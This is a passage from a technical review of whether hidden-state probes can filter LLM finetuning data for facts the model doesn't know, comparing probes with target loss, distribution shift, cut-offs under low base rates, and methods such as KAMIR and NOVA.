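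A screen that uses only the question would therefore tend to pass an unknown fact about a familiar subject if the model has a wrong association. Suppose the training data correctly states that Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model would have output Chicago. The hidden states look much as they do during successful recall, so the screen would keep the example. A screen based on entity scores would keep it too. These mistakes may be a small share of unknown examples, but they would be concentrated among the famous subjects that ordinary training data mentions most.

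The difference between associated and unassociated errors also affects training a model to admit ignorance. The researchers finetuned LaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When finetuned to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions with such errors. Replacing unknown targets with "I don't know" may therefore work much less well for associated errors, even if the screen finds them.

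### Probes against the target loss

A screen has an advantage over the detectors in that table because the training example includes the correct answer. If the model gives the wrong answer, Chicago, a probability of 0.7, it can give the correct answer, Honolulu, at most 0.3. The high probability of the model's own answer doesn't reveal the error, but the high loss on the target does. The target loss might therefore catch many of the wrong associations that probes miss. For the same reason, a probe that reads the training answer might do better than one that reads only the question.

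None of these studies compares a probe with the target loss at separating known from unknown training examples, which is the distinction that matters for screening, though two come close. In the study of associated errors, the best probe beat the probability of the model's answer by 0.07 for LLaMA and 0.03 for Mistral on unassociated errors, and by 0.20 and 0.17 on associated ones. But that probability was for the model's own answer, so these results don't show how well the loss of a correct target would do.

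In the hidden-knowledge study, the probe ranked answers much better than the model's probability for each answer did. The advantage shrank when Gekhman and colleagues used the scores to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples. The most probable answer was correct for 22.3% of questions and the probe's choice for 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer.

Ranking answers well also doesn't guarantee finding unknown examples. P(True) was the best of the three probability scores in every part of the hidden-knowledge study, but for PaLM 2, P(True) had mislabelled more known questions than SliCK did. The two results came from different models and prompts, but a probe that picks out correct answers could fail as a screen in the same way.

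Anyone who has labelled a sample to train a probe can easily test the probe against the target loss by computing the loss for the same examples and comparing the two AUROCs. Another useful test would be whether adding the probe improves a predictor that already uses the loss. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a similar design for a different question, whether a model will later change its answer. The researchers compare activations read just after the answer with a baseline that includes the answer's average log-probability, and they control for how often the model gets the question right in 20 attempts.

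SliCK labels would favour the target loss in such a test, because both depend on the exact wording of the target. In the Volvo example, the model gives "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero but may well answer "Volvo". Exact matching would count that answer as wrong, so the high loss would appear to correctly mark the fact as unknown, even though the model partly knows it. Labels from a judge that accepts other wordings would be fairer to the probe.

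### Facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce

A model can know a fact without producing it, and the probes in these studies were trained on labels that treat knowing and producing differently. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors made because the model lacks the answer (HK−) from errors made although it has the answer (HK+). Its procedure, WACK, asks the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. If all six answers are wrong, the question is labeled HK−. If all six are right, WACK asks the question again under a changed prompt and labels a wrong answer HK+. It sets aside questions that got some right and some wrong answers in the first six attempts.

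Depending on the prompt, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B got 4% to 24% of these well-known questions wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that contained false answers to other questions. But even a harmless instruction to be factual and precise caused errors on 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. Llama, for example, normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it gave the Arctic fox.

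Simhi and colleagues then told the models to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors but at most 3.2% of the HK− errors. So HK− mostly picks out answers that a better prompt can't recover. HK− is still a looser category than Unknown in SliCK, because some answers that would turn up in 170 attempts won't turn up in six.

HK+ errors can make a probe's training labels unreliable. FactCheckmate and *No Answer Needed* labelled each question from a single answer, so the model would get some of their "wrong" questions right under another prompt. A screen trained on such labels would learn to discard facts that the model knows. Simhi and colleagues report that linear probes can tell HK+, HK− and correct answers apart better than chance, but a developer can avoid the confusion more simply by labelling each question under several prompts.

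Hidden knowledge is harder to deal with, because sampling more answers doesn't reveal it. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Under a stricter definition, which also required the correct answer to have a probability below 1%, the share was 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions that the model never got right. SliCK would almost certainly label these examples Unknown, while an answer-reading probe could classify them as known.

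Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew a similar distinction without looking at hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models in two ways. A model *encodes* a fact if, given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, it can complete the passage or answer a question placed after it. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions about it. Two ask for the object, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In each case, the model gave eight answers, and more than half of the gradable ones had to be correct.

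By this measure, the strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without a reasoning step. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones, but it could directly recall only 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the unpopular ones. Smaller models encoded fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

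Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that appears hidden may depend on context, and that the right prompt would bring it out. However, their definition of knowing a fact is stricter than SliCK's, which makes the gap look wider. Under their definition, a model that answers the direct questions but fails one of the reverse questions doesn't know the fact, whereas under SliCK, one correct answer is enough to take a question out of the Unknown category.

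### Which facts should a screen count as unknown?

When the model is strong and the data resembles Wikipedia, a screen that removes only facts the model has not encoded would delete almost nothing, while one that removes every fact the model can't produce would delete many more. The choice between them depends on which of these facts cause harm in training. The finetuning experiments don't settle this because they did not separate Unknown examples into facts the model had encoded and facts it had not.

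The competing explanations of the harm lead to different predictions about facts that a model stores but can't produce. If finetuning teaches a model to answer beyond what it can recall, as Gao argued, these facts should be about as harmful as missing ones. If the harm comes from new facts interfering with old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues argue, they may be fairly safe, because the model has less to learn. They might even help, since training on MaybeKnown examples improved PaLM 2's recall of other facts that it produced only some of the time. But WeaklyKnown examples, which the model produced occasionally, did harm with long training, so being stored is evidently not enough to make a fact safe.

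The obvious experiment is to split Unknown examples by whether an answer-reading probe or a passage-completion test finds the fact, then finetune on each group separately. Until someone does this, it is safer to count a fact as unknown when the model doesn't produce it under any of several prompts, because the harm has been measured on examples of that kind. A screening probe should therefore be trained on labels that use this definition. The *Inside-Out* probe was trained to recognise correct answers instead, so it could let through some facts that SliCK classifies as Unknown.

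## Does a probe trained on trivia questions work on real instruction data?

Trivia questions are convenient for training a probe because each has one short answer, which a program can compare with the model's own. Instruction data is rarely this simple. A request may be vague or misspelled, and the response may run to several paragraphs. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the probe's training data differs from the data it later scores.

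A shift can change the ranking so that unknown examples no longer score higher than known ones. It can also leave the ranking intact but make the old cut-off remove too many or too few examples. The token the probe reads may also no longer hold the relevant information. The table gives the main risk for each change.

| What changes | Trivia questions | Instruction data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
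| Length | One fact | A dozen or more claims | Wrong token |
| Entities | One name | Several names, or none | Wrong token |
| Topic | A few relations, such as birthplace | Almost anything | Ranking |
| Wording and language | Clean English templates | Typos, slang, other languages | Ranking |
| Author of the answer | Often the model itself | People or other models | Ranking |
| Share of unknown facts | 36% of EntityQuestions for PaLM 2 | 21% of OASST1 claims for Qwen 3 4B, perhaps far less elsewhere | Cut-off |

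The last column is partly inference, because none of the studies below tests these changes one at a time on Unknown examples. Most of them trained probes to detect false statements or wrong answers, which is a different target because a true response can still contain facts that the base model can't recall.

### From trivia questions to biographies

The most encouraging result comes from KEEN, the probe that scores how much a model knows about a named entity. Gottesman and Geva applied probes fitted to trivia questions, unchanged, to 500 people whose biographies the models had written. They compared each person's score with the share of claims in the biography that Wikipedia supported. Only one person in the biography data also appeared in the trivia training set.

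The table compares these probes with probes trained on biographies from the start. It covers the variants that take vocabulary scores as input instead of raw hidden states. Each number is the correlation between a probe's output and the share of supported claims.

| Model and probe | Trained on biographies | Trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, whole vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Vicuna 13B, whole vocabulary | 0.66 | 0.61 |
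| Pythia 12B, 50 tokens | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna 13B, 50 tokens | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The two columns come from different groups of people, so small gaps between them mean little. For Pythia, though, the gap is large. The whole-vocabulary probe accounts for 56% of the variation when trained on biographies and 32% when trained on trivia.

The 50-token probe for Pythia lost even more, perhaps because its tokens included "Players", on which football clubs scored high. That token helps tell clubs from other subjects in a trivia dataset but is less useful when every subject is a person. The whole-vocabulary probes still reached 0.57 and 0.61 among people alone, which is evidence that KEEN measures more than entity type.

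However, the transferred probe may measure little more than fame. It scored 0.61 for Vicuna, slightly below the 0.65 for the logarithm of page views.

This was also an easy test of transfer, because only what the score had to predict changed. KEEN still received just the name, in the same short prompt and without a biography, and used the same token. A correlation also can't show whether a cut-off chosen on trivia would suit the new data.

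A screen usually has to work on text that its own model didn't write. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports that its probes transfer to other models' outputs and use up to 100 times less computation than competing methods. This suggests that a probe can still work on text from another source. But a factuality probe should give any true claim a good score, even if the base model doesn't know it, and a screen should flag claims the model doesn't know.

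*FacLens* (2025) predicts from a question's hidden states whether a model will answer wrongly, and reports that the probe transfers from one language model to another. If so, some of what it detects must be common to those models, such as how obscure a question is. Transfer can therefore be a warning sign that a probe may not be specific to what one model knows. A developer could use such a probe as a starting point for a new model, but a text embedding would serve much the same purpose.

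### Finding the right token in a long response

With a trivia question, a probe can read the end of the question or the end of the answer. A long response to an instruction has hundreds of tokens, and the last one is often a poor choice. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared probes that detect wrong answers at different layers and tokens of Mistral 7B Instruct. The probes worked best at the exact answer tokens, the words that determine whether the answer is correct.

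Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, measured how much worse a probe performs when it reads too late in the output. They trained small neural networks on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer was right. The networks read either the last token of the output or the last token of its first sentence, where models usually state the answer. The table gives AUROC for the two datasets that required the model to answer from memory.

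| Model and questions | End of the output | End of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HotpotQA | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.815 |

Llama often kept writing after it had answered, up to a limit of 30 tokens, while Mistral usually stopped. So at most a couple of dozen extra tokens lowered the score for Llama on TriviaQA by 0.13. Some of the extra text was junk that a human-written response wouldn't contain, such as the same location repeated. But in one case Llama gave Anne Rice's birth date and then moved on to her novels, and good long responses also move from one fact to the next.

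Wang and colleagues consider exact answer tokens impractical for detecting hallucinations, because finding them requires the correct answer. A screen for short question-answer pairs doesn't have this problem, because the training example contains the answer. For a long response, another model would first have to find the claims, which would bring back some of the work that Recall Rewrite requires.

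Even at the right token, the hidden state depends on everything the response has already stated. If a biography mentions a birthplace in its first sentence and again in its fifth, the model can copy it the second time, and the probe may then classify the second mention as a known fact. Isolated questions, which the probe was trained on, don't include this kind of earlier context.

Entity scores are less reliable when a claim links several names. A model may know a lot about Warsaw and about Poland-Lithuania without knowing when Warsaw became the capital. Neither the average nor the lower of the two scores would show that the model lacks this fact.

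Judging a whole response by its worst claim doesn't work well either. The OASST1 responses had an average of 11.5 claims that needed stored knowledge. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 20% of known claims, and its mistakes are independent. A response with 11 known claims then has a 1 − 0.8¹¹ = 91% chance of at least one false alarm. Deleting every flagged response would remove most of the dataset, so a developer would have to cut or rewrite individual claims instead.

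Long text also weakens the alternatives to probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), researchers asked two Llama models to identify their own hallucinations. The models did much worse on long responses, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, than on TriviaQA. The researchers recommend using internal representations instead.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports that output probability and entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) don't reliably beat guessing on long responses. So the loss over a whole response is probably a weak alternative to a probe. Wu and colleagues' results with UNIT suggest that probabilities are more useful when a method scores each claim separately.

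### New topics change the ranking and the best layer

A probe can perform worse even when it moves between two sets of short questions. In the HalluSAE comparison, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 on HaluEval to 0.64 on TriviaQA, while the small neural network's fell by only about 0.05. TriviaQA may be harder, so poor transfer may not explain the whole drop.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists several other studies in which probes for true statements failed on new datasets and tasks. It also cites one of these studies, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, as evidence that probes may transfer between tasks that require similar skills. If that holds for screening, a trivia probe is more likely to work on factual questions in a chat dataset than on requests for advice or code.

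In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that every detector they analysed performed close to chance on data unlike its training data. They traced much of the detectors' success on the RAGTruth benchmark to a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for it, the best detectors did no better than supervised linear probes.

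RAGTruth consists of answers based on retrieved documents, so the result is only loosely related to recall from memory. But trivia data could contain similar shortcuts. EntityQuestions has a fixed wording for each relation, so a probe could learn that questions with one wording are usually Unknown. Measuring AUROC within each relation would expose this before using the probe on other data.

The fame of the subjects matters too, because the associated errors that probes tend to miss in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* are far more common for famous people. If the best AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the others, held at every level of fame, weighting them by the share of each kind of error would give

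least popular people: 0.99 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.93
most popular people: 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.86

The real gap may differ because the researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error. Still, a probe will probably do better in tests on obscure trivia subjects than on instruction data about famous ones.

The best layer also shifts with the data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on three datasets. For a probe applied just before the answer, the median best layer was 58% of the way through the model for TriviaQA, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical exams. A layer chosen on trivia could therefore be far from the best one for medical questions.

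A poorly chosen layer can make a probe perform much worse. Wang and colleagues compared seven automatic rules for picking a layer, including on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the layers these rules picked gave AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.81.

Probing a layer close to the best one hurts performance much less than probing a distant one. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the best layer was 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen, but on one dataset Qwen's layers 17 to 21 all had an AUROC above 0.93. Averaging the predictions of several good layers improved on the best single layer by at most 0.009. A developer therefore only needs to find the right range of layers.

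Wang and colleagues' rule finds this region without labels. At each layer, it estimates how many independent dimensions it takes to describe the variation in the hidden states. This number tends to peak in the middle of the model and again near the end, and the rule picks the first lasting peak. They suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects the choice of words.

On the base Llama model, the label-free rule for choosing a layer had an average AUROC of 0.790 over five question datasets. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss gave 0.785, so someone who already has labels from the target data can try every layer instead. But this comparison used 10,000 labelled answers per dataset, and the rule may be more useful when there are only a few hundred.

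### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues tested how much a probe depends on wording. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating the statements, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so any loss of accuracy can't come from using a probe trained on the original wording.

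With simple statements in their original form, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it. The AUROC fell fastest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

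Even probes retrained on messy prompts lost accuracy, so a trivia probe with no messy text in its training data would probably do worse. Retraining it with labels from the target data might not fix the ranking either. Questioning the model is less affected, because a person or program can word the question clearly even when the training example is badly written.

A developer could compare the perplexity of the instruction data with that of the trivia questions for an early warning that the probe may not work. This check would miss translation, which hardly changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the neural-network probe. These alterations are artificial, and Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which may lower the AUROC less.

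### When unknown facts become rare

A cut-off can fail on instruction data even if the probe ranks examples there as well as it did on trivia questions. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and its scores for known and unknown examples follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 20% of the known examples catches 64% of the unknown ones. The table applies this cut-off to datasets of 10,000 examples.

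| Share unknown | Unknown examples flagged | Known examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are unknown | Share unknown after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2,304 of 3,600 | 1,280 of 6,400 | 64% | 20% |
| 20% | 1,280 of 2,000 | 1,600 of 8,000 | 44% | 10% |
| 5% | 320 of 500 | 1,900 of 9,500 | 14% | 2.3% |

The AUROC is 0.80 in every row. When 36% of the examples are unknown, the developer deletes about one known example for every two unknown ones, but when only 5% are unknown, the developer deletes almost six known examples for each unknown one.

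A stricter cut-off deletes fewer known examples, but it also catches few unknown ones when they are rare. If at least half of the deleted examples must be unknown, the same probe can catch 88% of the unknown examples when they make up 36% of the data, but only about 7% when they make up 5%.

The same problem affects a probe that outputs probabilities. If only the share of unknown examples has changed, we can correct each probability through its odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

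new odds = old odds × (new unknown share ÷ new known share) ÷ (old unknown share ÷ old known share)

If the share of unknown examples falls from 36% to 5%, the odds that an example is unknown are multiplied by (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.36 ÷ 0.64) = 0.094. An example that the probe scored at 50% has odds of 1, so its new odds are 0.094 and its new probability is about 9%. To flag the examples that are more likely unknown than known, the developer would have to raise the cut-off from 50% to 91%.

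This correction requires the share of unknown examples in the new data, which we can't reliably estimate from the probe's output. In the 5% row, the probe flags 2,220 examples. It would flag just as many in a dataset with no unknown examples if the new wording raised its false-alarm rate from 20% to 22.2%. We need labels from the new data to distinguish these two cases.

### Checking the probe on the target data

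The developer can get these labels by questioning the base model about a few hundred examples from the instruction dataset. A sample of 300 OASST1 responses would contain about 3,450 claims that need stored knowledge, about 710 of them unknown to the base model. At the rates Becker and colleagues paid, running Recall Rewrite on this sample would cost about $3.80 in fees, and the base model would generate about 34,500 answers. Claims from the same response tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 3,450 unrelated questions would.

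Data with short answers and few unknown facts requires more care. If 5% of examples are unknown, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 of them. A measured AUROC of 0.80 would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, compared with ±0.06 if 36% were unknown.

The developer can find more unknown examples with 300 labels by using the trivia probe to choose which examples to label. In the 5% example, labelling 200 flagged examples and 100 others should turn up about 31 unknown ones, twice as many as a random sample of 300. The labels would also show that about 14% of the flagged examples are unknown, with a margin of error of 5 points.

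The developer has to weight the labels to estimate figures for the whole dataset, because each flagged example in the sample represents about 11 in the dataset and each unflagged example represents about 78. The estimate of how many unknown examples the probe misses would be rough, because only about two of the 100 unflagged examples in the sample would be unknown.

The developer should use one part of the labels to choose the layer, token and cut-off, and keep the rest for the final test. All claims from one response should go in the same part, and preferably so should all claims about one person. Otherwise the probe could do well on the test by recognising text or names from its training data.

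The developer can also use the labels to choose a repair. If the AUROC on the new data is close to its value on trivia, it is enough to recalibrate the probe by measuring what share of examples is unknown at each score and setting the cut-off accordingly. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help if the AUROC has fallen sharply. In that case, the developer can try other layers and tokens or fit a new probe to the new labels.

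It may be better to fit a new probe from the start. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 trivia questions to find a robust direction, although instruction data with few unknown claims will probably require more examples. The developer can use the held-out labels to compare the new probe directly with the recalibrated trivia probe and UNIT's claim-level probabilities. If none of them ranks the claims well, the developer can still question the model about the whole dataset, which is slower.

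## Does finetuning on probe-selected data reduce hallucination?

A probe may rank examples well by whether the model knows them, but it is useless as a filter if finetuning on the examples it keeps doesn't reduce hallucination. A full test would fit a probe on a labelled sample, delete the examples it flags as unknown, and finetune one model on the rest and another on a random selection of the same size. It would then compare how often each model hallucinates. No study appears to have done all of this. The closest ones either don't measure hallucination or require generating so much text that they lose a probe's speed advantage.

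Activations can also guide data selection for other purposes. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each example by multiplying its activations at each layer by a vector for that layer and summing the results, which is the same arithmetic as a linear probe. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) does something similar with sparse-autoencoder activations. Both methods select examples that suit a target task or ability, so they show that selecting data by activations is practical, but not that it can find facts the model doesn't know.

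### KAMIR: training on unfamiliar data often worked better

Park (2025), in *Does This Look Familiar to You?*, came closer, with a classifier that sorts training data by how familiar it looks to the model. The method is called KAMIR (Knowledge Analysis via Model Internal Representations). It gives the model an example without any instructions and lets it generate up to 100 tokens. At the last token, it compares the hidden state of each layer, Hₐ, with that of the final layer, H_K:

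Sₐ = (Hₐ · H_K) ÷ (‖Hₐ‖ × ‖H_K‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarities, one per layer, are the only input to a small neural network.

Park labeled the classifier's training data by topic and date rather than by questioning the model. The familiar class consisted of documents about well-known events, people and companies from before the model's release, and the unfamiliar class of documents about events, films and scientific papers from after it. Park then used the classifier to sort ordinary training sets, and finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base on equal numbers of familiar, unfamiliar or randomly chosen examples. The finetuning used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives scores in percent.

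| Training and test data | Before finetuning | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (reading comprehension) | 72.7 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| KorQuAD 1.1 (the same in Korean) | 68.9 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| TriviaQA | 40.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| SciQ (school science) | 96.6 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| KorMedMCQA (Korean medical exams) | 7.1 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.9 |

Unfamiliar data beat familiar data in every row of the table, but not in every other test. A model trained on familiar medical questions did slightly better on a second medical exam than one trained on unfamiliar questions (57.5% against 56.8%). When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it picked the summary from the model trained on familiar data in 50.3% of cases and the one from the model trained on unfamiliar data in 7.9%.

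Most of these results seem to favor deleting the familiar examples, which a filter for unknown facts would keep. But in SQuAD and KorQuAD, the passage in the prompt contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to have stored it. Training on familiar SQuAD examples even left the model ten points worse than before finetuning, which unknown facts can't explain. The classifier may have picked up differences in genre or style, since one of its classes contained scientific papers and the other texts about companies and public figures.

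The TriviaQA result is harder to dismiss. Park lists TriviaQA with the reading comprehension tasks but doesn't state whether the prompts included documents. If they didn't, the score is the same kind of hallucination measure that Gekhman and colleagues used. But Park never checked which questions the model could answer, so the "unfamiliar" questions aren't necessarily Unknown. They may include many that the model answers only some of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on such MaybeKnown examples scored 3.1 points higher than finetuning on HighlyKnown ones, close to Park's 3.8-point gap. Labelling a few hundred questions from each of Park's groups with SliCK would test this explanation.

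KAMIR also takes more than a single forward pass, because it generates 100 tokens. This requires less computation than SliCK's 170 short answers, which total about 850 tokens, but far more than reading one hidden state at the end of a question.

### NOVA: fewer hallucinations, but several responses per example

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*. Their method, NOVA, filters instruction data partly by hidden states and scores each example in two ways.

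The first score measures whether the model has a settled response to the instruction. The base model writes several responses, and NOVA takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each. If the responses agree in meaning, these vectors should lie close together. NOVA measures their spread as

F_ins = ½ log det(Σ) + constant

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and its determinant, det(Σ), grows as they spread out. A low value means that the responses are consistent.

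The base model may consistently give an answer that differs from the one in the training data, so the second score measures how often its responses match the training response. Another model groups the responses by meaning and finds the group that best matches the training response. If three of the base model's ten responses are in that group, the score F_res is 0.3. Familiarity is F_res ÷ F_ins, so it is high when the responses agree both with each other and with the training data.

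Si and colleagues combined this ranking with one from a separate model that rates the quality of each example. They finetuned LLaMA-3-8B on the top 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-4. The table compares the resulting model with models finetuned on other selections. FActScore measures the factual accuracy of generated biographies, and MT-Bench measures how well the model follows instructions.

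| Training data | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by familiarity and quality (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by Nuggets, an earlier method | 47.2 | 66.2 |

The gain doesn't come from refusals or shorter answers. The finetuned models answered every biography prompt, and the average number of facts per biography rose slightly, from 32.0 to 33.8. A 70-billion-parameter model improved too, from 53.7 to 60.9.

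It is less clear how much of the gain comes from avoiding unfamiliar facts. Nuggets selects examples that help the model with other tasks when used as demonstrations, regardless of familiarity, and it still gained 5.3 points, compared with NOVA's 8.6. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 5% of the data, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. The strongest evidence for familiarity is that adding it to the quality ranking raised FActScore from 43.7 to 50.5.

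Selecting examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucination most but badly damaged instruction following. Even a probe that finds unknown facts perfectly could have this side effect, because the most familiar examples may also be the simplest. Developers therefore need a second criterion if they keep only a small part of the dataset, but may not if they delete only the clearly unknown examples.

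The hidden states also contributed less than the overall result suggests. When Si and colleagues replaced them with vectors from a text embedding model applied to the same responses, FActScore fell only from 50.5 to 49.8. When they used hidden states to score the training response's match to the groups, FActScore was 47.8, slightly below the 48.3 they got without that score. They suggest that a model's hidden states represent a text poorly if the model didn't write it. Probes that read the training answer may have the same problem, though Si and colleagues used unsupervised clustering, not a trained probe.

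### How much could an imperfect filter gain?

Without a direct test, we can use Gekhman and colleagues' regression to roughly estimate the effect of a probe's errors. Suppose there are 10,000 short questions, 36% of them Unknown, and a probe correctly flags 70% of the Unknown examples but wrongly flags 30% of the Known ones. If the probe's scores for each group follow a bell curve, its AUROC is about 0.77, similar to that of the probes on single questions.

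The probe deletes 2,520 Unknown examples and 1,920 Known ones. It keeps 5,560 examples, of which 1,080, or 19%, are Unknown. If training then continues until the model has fitted all of them, the regression predicts

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.806 − 8.3 × 0.194 = 41.2%

The prediction is 38.6% without a filter and 44.2% with a perfect filter, so the probe would achieve a little under half of the possible gain.

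But this calculation is too optimistic. All the datasets behind the regression were the same size, so it can't show whether accuracy depends on the *share* of Known examples or on their *number*. Deleting Unknown examples raises only the share. In the deletion experiment, removing the Unknown half of a dataset raised accuracy after long training by about 4 points, from 38.8% to roughly 43%. The regression predicts a gain of 7.8 points if accuracy depends on the share and 4.2 if it depends on the number, so the result fits the second explanation much better.

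To count numbers, we divide by the original 10,000 examples instead of by the examples that remain. The table shows both versions.

| Training data | Known | Unknown | Accuracy if shares matter | Accuracy if numbers matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6,400 | 3,600 | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Random deletion of 4,440 | 3,558 | 2,002 | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| The probe | 4,480 | 1,080 | 41.2% | 39.3% |
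| Perfect filter | 6,400 | 0 | 44.2% | 41.6% |

In the last column, filtering with the probe improves accuracy by only 0.7 points, because removing the Unknown examples adds 2.1 points and losing the Known ones takes away 1.4. With early stopping, the net effect would be worse. The model wouldn't have fitted most of the Unknown examples anyway, so removing them would improve accuracy little, and losing the Known ones would still lower accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

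This version also gives a break-even point. Deleting a Known example costs 7.3 units and deleting an Unknown one gains 8.3, so the filter helps only if more than

7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 8.3) = 47%

of the deleted examples are Unknown. In this dataset, 57% are. If only 5% of the dataset were Unknown, the same probe would delete 350 Unknown examples and 2,850 Known ones, and accuracy would *fall* by about 1.8 points.

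These numbers come from correlations in one model trained on 6,142 short questions at a time. In a much larger dataset, losing 30% of the Known examples would probably matter less, because the model would still have plenty to learn from. A developer can check this by training on random subsets of different sizes. If accuracy hardly changes with size, false alarms do almost no harm, and the developer can set a much stricter cut-off for the probe.

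### Which examples the probe gets wrong

Known examples aren't equally useful, though the regression treats them alike. With PaLM 2's categories, the 6,400 Known examples would be 2,400 HighlyKnown, 2,300 MaybeKnown and 1,700 WeaklyKnown. The probe's 1,920 false alarms could be spread across these categories in very different ways.

| Where the false alarms fall | HighlyKnown kept | MaybeKnown kept | WeaklyKnown kept |
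|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1,680 | 1,610 | 1,190 |
| On WeaklyKnown examples first | 2,400 | 2,080 | 0 |
| On MaybeKnown examples first | 2,400 | 380 | 1,700 |

The prediction is the same for all three rows, but the last would probably do the most harm. The 3.1-point gap between training on MaybeKnown and on HighlyKnown examples is much larger than the filter's 0.7-point gain. The remaining 380 MaybeKnown examples would reduce the loss by an unknown amount.

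A probe for answer confidence is more likely to produce something like the second row, since it should give its lowest scores to facts that the model almost never recalls. Wrongly deleting WeaklyKnown examples may even help, because they did harm with long training. An entity score is riskier because it can flag every fact about a moderately well-known person, including those that the model recalls under some prompts. A developer can check for this by labeling a sample of the deleted examples with SliCK and counting how many are MaybeKnown.

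The unknown examples that a probe misses also differ in how much harm they do. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks that involved unknown facts, then tested them on variants of the same tasks. Performance fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants with different wording but the same meaning. So a missed example will probably do more damage if its wording resembles the questions that users ask. A probe with a good average AUROC could still miss many examples in one common question format, which is another reason to measure its accuracy separately for each format.

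### Deleting, rewriting or relabelling the flagged examples

Deleting whole examples suits trivia, where each example is a single fact. It discards too much when responses are long, because deleting a response for one unknown claim also removes all the claims the model knows. Recall Rewrite, which removes individual claims instead, kept 87% to 88% of all claims in OASST1.

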